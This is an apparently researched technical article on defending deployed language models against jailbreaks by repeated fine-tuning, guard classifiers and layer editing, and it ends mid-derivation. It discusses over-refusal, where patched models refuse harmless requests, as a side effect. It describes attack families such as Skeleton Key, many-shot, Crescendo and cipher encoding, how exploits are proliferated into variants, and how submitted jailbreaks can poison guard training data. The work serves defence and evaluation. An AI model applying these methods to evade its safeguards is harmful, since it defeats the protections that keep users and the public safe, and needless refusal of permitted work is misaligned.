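# Patching newly discovered jailbreaks by repeated fine-tuning or by model editing

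## Why deployed models need repeated jailbreak patches

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train refusals into their models before release, but users and researchers keep finding new inputs that get past them. A developer that hosts its own model can respond with a patch, which is any update to the deployed system that stops a known jailbreak. A patch may or may not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In practice, making one patch is easier than making dozens in a row without degrading the model.

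GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, went through a typical round of jailbreaking and patching. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, The Decoder reported, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

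### Measuring an attack and its side effects

Researchers measure the strength of a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is usually another language model, and the ASR depends on its criteria. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted a response as a success only if GPT-4 judged that it did more than restate the question, answered as the attacker wanted, and contained some of the requested content. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human annotators on about 95% of 640 responses.

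An ASR is also hard to interpret without a baseline, which is how often the model answers the same questions with no jailbreak. The same researchers put 160 forbidden questions to GPT-3.5 without a jailbreak, and it answered 44% of them. The models answered quite freely on some topics that usage policies forbade, such as political campaigning. The attack may therefore account for very little of a reported ASR of 50%.

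The most common side effect of a patch is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, often because they contain words or topics linked with harm. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR says little about how good a patch is unless the over-refusal rate is also reported.

### Where a patch can go

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A first matrix W₁ and a simple nonlinear function σ turn the token's vector h into a longer vector k = σ(W₁h). A second matrix W₂ turns k into an output v = W₂k, which the model adds back to h. The editing literature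 calls k the key and v the value because W₂ behaves somewhat like a lookup table, in which k encodes which patterns occur in the text so far and W₂ returns what to add in response. Many recent models add a gate to the first step, but W₂ has the same role.

The most familiar way to patch a model is fine-tuning, which is further training by gradient descent on new examples. For jailbreak patches, these are mostly jailbreak prompts paired with refusals. The training program measures the error L between the model's output and the desired output, computes how L would change with each weight, and moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that reduces L, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. It repeats this over many batches of examples and can change every weight in the model.

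LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, B and A, beside each chosen matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can later merge BA into W, after which the model runs as fast as before. Although BA has a restricted form, merging it can change nearly every entry of W, so LoRA still spreads a patch over a great many weights.

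Model editing changes a few chosen weights to alter one behaviour, often by using a formula and without training the whole model. Suppose a jailbreak reliably produces a key k* at one feed-forward layer. An editor can then solve for a change Δ to the layer's last matrix, W₂, such that (W₂ + Δ)k* equals a value that leads to a refusal, while Δk stays near zero for the keys that ordinary text produces. How well this works depends on whether jailbreak keys and ordinary keys are well separated.

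A developer can also patch a model without changing its weights, by retraining a guard classifier (a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs) or adding an instruction to the hidden text that precedes every conversation. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model, lists several layers of defence: trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse.

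Changing a model's weights carries a risk that patches outside the model avoid. A model's behaviours share weights, so an update that adds one refusal can disturb something else. Forgetting is the loss of a behaviour the model had before the update, such as a refusal added by an earlier patch or a general skill. Drift is the gradual movement of a model's outputs away from those of the released version as updates accumulate. It can go unnoticed for a long time because no single update has to cause a visible failure.

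### Old prompts die, new ones do not

Model updates can weaken known jailbreak prompts without stopping attacks run afresh against the new version. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, all now retired, with hand-written jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from online communities. Each of 390 forbidden questions was tried with 24 of these prompts and counted as a success if any of them worked. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The November snapshot answered 34.4% of the questions without a jailbreak when each was asked 25 times, so by then the old prompts added only about 17 percentage points. Takemoto also ran an automated attack afresh against each snapshot, rewording every question until one version succeeded. Its ASR stayed above 80%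 on all three.

Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. In February 2024, partway through the study, OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a newer version. Hand-written prompts then lost most of their effect, and so did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Three methods that search automatically for new prompts (GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP) remained fairly consistent in their effectiveness. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and its results barely changed. This rough comparison suggests that the update made the other attacks on GPT-3.5 less effective. Neither research team could see what OpenAI had changed, so the improvement may have come from deliberate patches or from better safety training in general.

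Replaying an old jailbreak prompt against a patched system tests only whether that prompt still works. An adaptive attack, meaning a new one designed against the patched system, is a harder test, and a patch that blocks every replayed prompt can still fail it.

Jailbreaks change quickly enough that a detector trained only once can miss more of them within months. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector, a small language model with three billion parameters, on the first month of human-labelled data and did not update it for the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

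They then tried retraining it every week on its own labels. The current detector labelled the week's traffic, the researchers treated those labels as correct, and they trained the next version on everything gathered so far. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% this caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, against 95.8% for the detector they never retrained. Having people label every new sample each week did no better. The cost in human labels was therefore one month's worth and nothing after that, provided the first month was really a month. With one week of labelled data to start from, the method slipped, as these detection rates at a 0.3% false-positive rate show:

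| Updating method | First month labelled by people | First week labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly, people label all new data | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |

Updating a detector less often also makes it miss more jailbreaks. One that started from one week of labels and retrained itself monthly caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, hardly more than one that was never retrained.

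These results somewhat overstate how well self-training works. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by sampling from only 76 distinct prompts on a sharing website, weighted by users' votes. They also assumed that attackers do not try to evade the detector. On two kinds of computer-optimised attack absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10% of the prompts that had obtained harmful answers. A second method caught 79% and 51%. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, pairs the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and counts how many different kinds of harmful answer the model gives. This method is slower and less accurate on familiar attacks, but it can alert an analyst to a new family of attacks.

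The detector is a patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged, and Piet and colleagues chose it partly for speed. They note that because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, the safety training in deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

### How long a current model holds out

Defences have improved a good deal since GPT-3.5. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) on the older system, but over seven hours and a novel attack on the newer one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

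The gains are smaller elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), AISI's Xander Davies reported that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls attack time a rough metric, which seems fair, since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI also found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). Robustness came from effort spent on defences. If that holds, developers cannot expect more capable models to make patching unnecessary.

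*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled attack prompts against the models. It then estimated the cost, for an attacker with the same toolkit, of finding a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the domains tested and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000.

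That last result differs from AISI's experience with GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones reported, and AISI expected further work to turn up similar methods. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI recombined known techniques and assumed a low-effort attacker, whereas AISI's experts invent new attacks and tested before launch. A developer that patches diligently would probably score well against known techniques, but that score doesn't show how the system would fare against a new one.

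OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain if the test set is representative, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

### How reports reach developers

Government testers report some jailbreaks to developers under standing arrangements. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and to policy or classifier changes, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post. Davies describes the same cycle of finding, reporting and fixing with Anthropic.

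Other jailbreaks come through bounties. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one that OpenAI opened for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The bounty covered the model only inside OpenAI's Codex desktop application.

Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue searching during deployment. According to that model's system card, when OpenAI receives a report of a jailbreak, it reproduces the jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. The system card for GPT-6 Astra adds regression testing against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. A regression suite here is a fixed set of tests, including all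 earlier jailbreaks, that the developer reruns after each patch.

None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because people run their own copies and, as AISI points out, the developer can no longer patch them.

### Speed, narrow effect, repeatability

A useful patch has to be quick to develop. If experts can find a new attack in an afternoon, a fix that takes months leaves the model vulnerable for most of the time it is deployed, so some researchers try to build patches from a handful of examples. The patch must also be narrow, so that it stops the jailbreak without affecting harmless requests, and repeatable, so that the developer can apply another a week later without undoing the first.

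These demands conflict. A quick patch is based on few examples, which do not determine how far it should generalise. If the patch matches the reported wording too closely, a reworded request gets through, as Takemoto's attack did on every snapshot. A broader patch starts to block similar but harmless requests. This is especially difficult to avoid in cybersecurity because, as the blogger thezvi observes in *GPT-5.6*, defending code involves much of the same work as attacking it. A patch therefore cannot cleanly separate two requests that differ mainly in the intentions of the person asking.

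In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles harmful requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But Astra is a new model trained with new methods, so the claim is weak evidence of what an overnight update can achieve.

Repeatability makes the other two demands harder to meet. The twentieth weight patch starts from a model that nineteen earlier patches have already altered. The regression suite has grown with each patch, so careful testing takes longer when the developer wants to move quickly. Small side effects may also add up. A patch that raises over-refusal by half a percentage point would look harmless in most published comparisons, but if the effects simply summed, forty such patches would make the model refuse an extra fifth of harmless requests. The effects might instead cancel, level off or compound, and testing only the first patch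 would not show which.

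## Preparing the patch data and the tests it must pass

A report of a new jailbreak may contain only one prompt, one harmful request and the answer the model should have refused to give. Training a patch takes hundreds or thousands of examples, both harmful and harmless, and the developer needs separate test cases to check whether the patch worked and what else it changed.

### From one report to a data set

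The developer begins by reproducing the jailbreak. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a reported prompt doesn't work. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares judge scores across ten answers to each prompt. The scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top.

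The next step is to split the prompt into what Piet and colleagues call the exploit (the text that gets past the refusal training) and the payload (the harmful request). They used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which split prompts correctly 95% of the time. Other payloads can then be put into the same exploit, as their monitoring method does, to test how general the attack is. They count a jailbreak as universal if it produces at least five different kinds of harmful answer. A prompt tailored to a single request fails this test, often because the model answers the original payload instead of the new one.

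The developer can now generate variants, which are new prompts that apply the same exploit to other payloads. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) call this proliferation in *Rapid Response*. They gave an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, one observed jailbreak and a new harmful request, and had it summarise the jailbreak's strategy before writing a prompt of the same type. Unlike proliferation, which imitates a known attack, automated red-teaming looks for new ones, as does lifelong training in which an attacking model and a defending model keep adapting to each other.

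Some variants come out wrong. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the generating model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote one for instructions on building a device that warns a community of an emergency. Training a patch to refuse that prompt would teach it to refuse a harmless request, so a person or a program has to check the variants. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that updates itself in production. One software agent generates data from a description of each new technique and at least 30 examples of it, and another screens the results.

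Harmless examples keep the patch from blocking harmless requests, and they should resemble the harmful examples in both exploit and payload. For a role-play exploit with chemistry payloads, the data should include harmless role-play and ordinary chemistry questions. Otherwise a model can fit the training data perfectly by refusing all role-play or all chemistry. A guard classifier needs only a "block" or "allow" label for each example. Training the patch into the model itself requires a refusal for each harmful prompt and a normal answer for each harmless one. The released model can write the normal answers.

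Test cases should be set aside from the pool before anyone generates variants. Variants of one prompt can be near-copies, so if some are in the training data and others in the test, the patched model can pass by memorising them. For a similar reason, Piet and colleagues gave a different payload to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that detectors could not simply learn common phrases.

Jailbreak reports from outside are also untrusted data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker who corrupts 1% of the training data through submitted jailbreaks can make a guard block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen type, or miss harmful ones. They note that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response approach in production. Screening helped, but their screening model still missed about 10% of corrupted reports.

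### What one example per attack can achieve

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to test how far a handful of examples can go. It has six attack families, each with a changed version that the defences never saw during training:

| Family | General approach | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works | Adds translation, misspelling and random characters |
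| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside a code or table task | Hides it inside a prose task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to change its own rules | Adds a further instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards the request | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

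The researchers ran the attacks on three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests: one to get training examples, one to test the same attacks, and one to test variants of them. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all now old. A classifier, Llama-Guard-2, screened the user's input to each model. For each attack family, the researchers tried 1,000 times to generate variants.

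The study compared five defences, all using these variants. Guard fine-tuning trained Llama-Guard-2, using LoRA, on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and an equal number of harmless queries. Guard few-shot did not change the guard's weights, but included the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new input. The embedding defence turned prompts into vectors and fitted a simple statistical classifier to them. The regex defence used a language model to write text-matching patterns, and the defence prompt added a generated reminder to the end of the user's message. All five leave the protected model's weights unchanged, so the study is better evidence about patch data than about fine-tuning or editing the model itself.

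Guard fine-tuning did best. With one observed example per family, it cut the ASR by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on the changed versions, averaged across models. These are relative reductions, so an ASR of 50% would fall to 0.2% on the same attacks and 3.2% on the changed versions. The regex defence also cut the ASR on the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but it reduced the ASR much less on the changed versions, as one would expect of a method that matches text. ASR generally fell further when the defences saw more examples.

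Adding variants cut the average ASR under guard fine-tuning across both test sets from 12%, with one example per family, to about 1.3%, with 1,000 attempts per family. A better generating model helped less. Moving from the weakest (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered the ASR by about 40%, though not steadily. The defence prompt beat guard fine-tuning without variants and hardly improved when they were added.

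All five defences made the system refuse more harmless queries, guard fine-tuning the least. Peng and colleagues had set the guard's blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The harmless queries were also easy, since they came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and filters had removed inappropriate content. The guard had trained on queries from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably explains part of its low refusal rate. The result suggests that ordinary users would see few extra refusals, but it is weak evidence of how the guard would treat harmless queries that sound harmful, such as a nurse asking which painkillers are dangerous together.

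The benchmark also trains on all the families together, so it cannot show whether a patch for one survives later patches for others.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automated an earlier step, noticing that an attack is new. Its guard, a small model with 137 million parameters, measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of its training data and flags the outliers. It caught 95.5% of jailbreaks from ten attack types. It then trained on flagged prompts one at a time and needed a median of two updates to reach its best block rate on a given attack. But the non-jailbreak prompts in the detection test were all plain natural language, so the test doesn't measure how often a harmless prompt in an odd format, such as a long block of code, would trigger a mistaken update.

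### A new request or a new attack

Splitting prompts into exploits and payloads shows that a patch has to generalise in two directions. It should block the same attack when it carries a new harmful request, and it should block the same request when it arrives under a new attack. Success in one direction does not imply success in the other. Suppose one patch has learned to recognise the wording of an attack and another has learned to recognise the topics of the requests. Their ASRs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

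| | Requests in the patch data | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the patch data | Wording patch 2%, topic patch 2% | Wording patch 3%, topic patch 70% |
| New attack | Wording patch 75%, topic patch 4% | Wording patch 75%, topic patch 70% |

A developer who tested only the original attack on the original requests would think both patches were excellent. The wording patch is also likely to make the model refuse harmless prompts in the same format, and the topic patch is likely to make it refuse harmless questions on the same subject.

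Peng and colleagues' tests cover the right-hand column. Their same-attack test uses new requests. Their changed-version test uses new requests and a modified attack, so a failure does not show which change caused it. Filling in all four cells requires a grid that pairs every request with every attack. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes combining 1,879 unsafe requests with ten attack types to produce 18,790 prompts. A developer can withhold some requests, some attacks, or both from such a grid.

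*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) comes close to testing the directions separately, in models that read images as well as text. Its defence estimates a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with jailbreaks and removes it. When the researchers estimated that direction from one harm category and tested it on four others, the average ASR stayed within 1.8 percentage points of the standard version's. Estimating it from a different data set changed the ASR by at most 1.7 points. The results are encouraging, but the data sets differed in their requests as well as their attacks.

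### The regression matrix

Once there are several patches, a single ASR no longer describes the system. Let A(i, j) be the ASR of jailbreak j after patch i, with row 0 for the released model. Patch j is the one made for jailbreak j. Here is an example with three patches and invented numbers:

| | Jailbreak 1 | Jailbreak 2 | Jailbreak 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| After patch 1 | 4% | 65% | 60% |
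| After patch 2 | 9% | 6% | 35% |
| After patch 3 | 22% | 5% | 3% |

Each diagonal entry, A(j, j), is the ASR that remains for jailbreak j right after its patch. Here these entries are 4%, 6% and 3%, and a developer who looked only at them would conclude that all three patches had worked.

Forgetting for jailbreak j after n patches is A(n, j) − A(j, j). For jailbreak 1 it is 22 − 4 = 18 percentage points, which means much of the old weakness has come back. For jailbreak 2 it is 5 − 6 = −1, a slight improvement. Jailbreak 3 has no forgetting yet because no later patch has been applied. The average over the two earlier jailbreaks is 8.5 points. The first column shows that patch 2 added 5 of jailbreak 1's 18 points and patch 3 added the other 13.

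The cells above the diagonal show how each patch affects jailbreaks that have not yet been patched. Patch 2 lowered the ASR of jailbreak 3 from 60% to 35%, so patch 3 accounts for only 32 points of the total 57-point drop. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another, compute similar measures from a matrix of accuracies. *Amnesia* (2026) describes backward transfer, which measures forgetting, and forward transfer, which measures how much earlier learning helps with later tasks.

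It is easy to mistake the diagonal for the last row. Yang and colleagues updated one guard on ten attacks in sequence and reported that it blocked 100% of test prompts for every attack, or 98% on average when they stopped each round of training early. They concluded that the guard retained what it had learned. But as they describe the procedure, they tested each attack after its own update, which gives the diagonal, A(j, j). To measure forgetting, they would have had to retest the first nine attacks after the tenth update, which gives the last row.

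Filling in the matrix takes more work as patches accumulate. With n patches, the matrix has n(n + 1)/2 cells on and below the diagonal, which is 820 for forty patches. At 100 prompts per cell, the whole series requires generating and judging 82,000 answers, including 4,000 for the fortieth patch.

Test results are comparable only if the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge stay the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of about 7.6 points. The previous version had found an increase of 19.8 points. According to the report, the smaller increase is not evidence that models had become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed. A developer who adopts a better judge partway through a series of tests can keep the results comparable by saving the old answers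 and rescoring them with the new judge.

### Testing for side effects

The regression matrix contains only harmful requests, so testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) describes XSTest as the first suite designed for this. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model can reduce over-refusal by refusing fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

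XSTest has become too easy for leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six commercial models, which refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts. The same models refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of the 1,319 harder prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which leaves more room to see a change. XSTest is still useful for weaker models. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model just fine-tuned for safety with a standard refusal text refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and only 76% of the unsafe ones.

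The 80,000 prompts in the full version of OR-Bench are machine-generated, so some may not be as harmless as intended. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a manually filtered subset of 962 prompts and fixes the revision of the data set, a sensible precaution for any test a developer plans to rerun for years. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a multi-turn test for patches against attacks that unfold over a conversation. A developer also needs harmless prompts written to resemble the particular jailbreak, because a general benchmark may contain none in that format.

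It also helps to record which part of the system refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A developer who saw only the 23.6% total might try to fix the model's weights, even though the classifier caused nearly three quarters of the refusals.

General ability tests, such as exam questions and programming tasks, can reveal damage unrelated to refusal. A model might still answer every harmless chemistry question but get more of them wrong than before the patch, which block rates would not show. When Yang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of their guard with LoRA, both methods reached a median block rate of 100% on new attacks. But on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, the guard's F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) was 0.80 after full fine-tuning and 0.85 after LoRA.

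A developer can also measure how far the patched model has diverged from the released one on ordinary prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token t:

D = Σₜ p₀(t) log [p₀(t) / pₙ(t)]

Here p₀ comes from the released model and pₙ from the model after n patches. D is zero when the two agree exactly, and the developer averages it over many positions in many texts. If the released model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the patched model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, D is about 0.037 (using natural logarithms). "Yes" is still the more likely answer in both models, so an exam would probably show no change. D can therefore reveal drift before anything fails, but it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. It also stays at zero for a patch outside the model, even if that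 patch blocks many harmless prompts.

All of these tests use prompts chosen in advance. Adaptive attacks search for weaknesses that the regression suite does not cover, including ones the patch created. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks. Since the attack changes with each patch, the developer should at least give the attacker the same number of hours or attempts each time. Otherwise, a rise in ASR might only reflect greater effort by the attacker.

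### Judge error and small samples

A measured ASR depends partly on the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If α is the true ASR, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a patch stops an attack completely, α is zero and the measured ASR equals the judge's false-positive rate, so a rate of 3% still gives a measured ASR of about 3%. The developer can correct for this if people have checked enough of the judge's verdicts to estimate both of its error rates.

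The judge's errors may also differ between two versions of a model. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it scores one at 46% and the other at 60% because its mistakes on the second are mostly false positives. A patch can cause such a shift by changing how the model refuses. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier recorded some answers from Anthropic's models as engaging with harmful prompts when they directed the user to support services, so a patch that taught this style of refusal could look like a failure.

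Over-refusal needs a separate judge because a refusal to a harmless question is safe text, so a safety classifier will pass it, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out. That paper counts refusals by matching stock phrases and cites evidence that the results agree closely with human judgement. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* instead uses GPT-4o to catch polite refusals that lack the usual phrases. The second approach seems more reliable for testing a patch, which may well change the wording of refusals.

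The test set can also include requests that the model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten political requests in the set used by Chu and colleagues, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A patch that made the model refuse those two would lower the ASR but make the model worse.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of Chu's 160 questions 50 times at a high randomness setting, with no jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model. More attempts also produce more judge errors, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for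 successes, independently each time, then 50 refusals have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success.

Even with a perfect judge, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an attack fails in all 100 trials after a patch. If the true ASR were p, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, so the attack could still work three times in a hundred. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses, gives a slightly higher upper limit of 3.7% because it allows for error in both directions. To show that the ASR is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 trials without a success, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. These figures assume independent trials, and a hundred variants of one reported prompt provide less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

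Forgetting is harder to measure because it is a difference between two uncertain numbers. If an ASR rises from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100, an approximate 95% interval for the change runs from −1.4 to +9.4 percentage points, which includes zero. With 1,000 trials each time, the same rates would give an interval of 2.3 to 5.7 points. A developer who checks forty old jailbreaks after each patch, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about two false alarms per patch.

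Slow damage can go unnoticed in this noise. The half-point rise in over-refusal imagined earlier is about one of XSTest's 250 prompts, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Comparing each version only with the one before it might therefore never reveal the damage, but comparing the fortieth version with the released model would show about 50 extra refusals.

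## Patching by repeated fine-tuning

With the patch data and tests ready, a developer can train the patch into the model's weights. The error L that training reduces is usually called the loss. For a set R of jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and a set H of harmless prompts paired with normal answers, a typical loss is

L(θ) = −mean_R log p_θ(r | x) − λ · mean_H log p_θ(y | x) + β · D

Here p_θ(r | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ responds to the prompt x with the refusal r, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that it responds with a normal answer y. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the released model and the patched one. The developer chooses λ and β, which set how much the last two terms count.

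The R term trains the model to refuse. A token's loss is its negative log probability, and the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the model gives the first three tokens of a refusal probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, their losses are 1.61, 0.11 and 0.05, so the first token accounts for 91% of the total. Training therefore mostly changes how the answer begins. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research that attributes the fragility of safety training to this concentration on the opening tokens, which later fine-tuning can easily change.

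The H term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. The penalty D limits changes in behaviour that the harmless answers do not determine. The developer has to measure D on harmless prompts, because on jailbreak prompts it would pull the model back towards answering. D and its gradient both start at zero, so the penalty has no effect until the first step has changed the model.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to give a short refusal when shown each jailbreak together with the plain harmful request. They mixed these examples with 20,000 harmless conversations and trained on the data three times in batches of 64, which takes at least 940 steps. They used no divergence penalty, and their learning rate was 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA.

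### Training only some layers

A developer can also restrict the training to a few layers, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) do with a method called LED in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. They first delete runs of consecutive layers and check whether the remaining model answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. The "safety layers" are the ones that appear most often in the deletions that make the model answer. In Mistral-7B, a small open model with 32 layers, these were layers 2 to 6.

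To find layers that lean towards a harmful answer, they then pass the vector at each layer through the model's final output step, which shows the token the model would produce if it stopped there. A layer becomes a target if the opening token of the harmful answer scores more than half as high as the top token. In Mistral, the targets were layers 29 to 31. They then train layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 by gradient descent until the vectors at the target layers decode to a refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, applies its loss only to the final output.

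On five kinds of attack, LED cut Mistral's ASR from between 85% and 100% to between 8% and 13%. LoRA trained on the same data left it between 34% and 71%, though it did much better with more data. With LED, training layer 26 alone barely helped. Training layers 2 to 9 gave a lower ASR than training LED's usual layers on three of the four attacks in that test, but it reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, from 7.26 to 6.64, compared with 7.08 for the usual layers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to oversensitivity to harmless queries that resemble harmful ones.

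Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, train the late layers directly. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, finds the layers most inclined to open with words of agreement such as "sure". It trains a copy of the model to give more harmful answers, which supplies varied bad examples, and then trains the original model away from them. The loss is

L = L_forget + λ · L_random + β · L_KL

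L_forget is the log probability of the harmful answers, so minimising it makes them less likely. L_random pairs harmful prompts with unrelated harmless text, and L_KL is the divergence penalty on harmless data. In Mistral, only parts of layers 29 and 30 change.

The results were poor. Mistral's ASR rose from 41% to 59% on one attack and from 63% to 75% on another, and stayed near 100% on a third, but a language-model judge rated the answers as less harmful on average. Llama 2's ASR fell by one and five percentage points on two attacks and rose by eight on the third. These results fit LED's finding that training a late layer alone barely helps, although the two methods also use different losses.

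Both teams call this editing because they locate a few layers linked to one behaviour and change only those. Zhao and colleagues also follow a classification that counts fine-tuning as one of three kinds of knowledge editing. But both methods compute the new weights by gradient descent, so they carry the same risk of forgetting as other fine-tuning. Neither team applied a second patch.

### How a later patch undoes an earlier one

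Suppose a developer has trained one patch and now trains another. Let g_new be the gradient of the new patch's loss and g_old the gradient of the loss on the old jailbreak. After one small step of size η on the new data, the old loss changes by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

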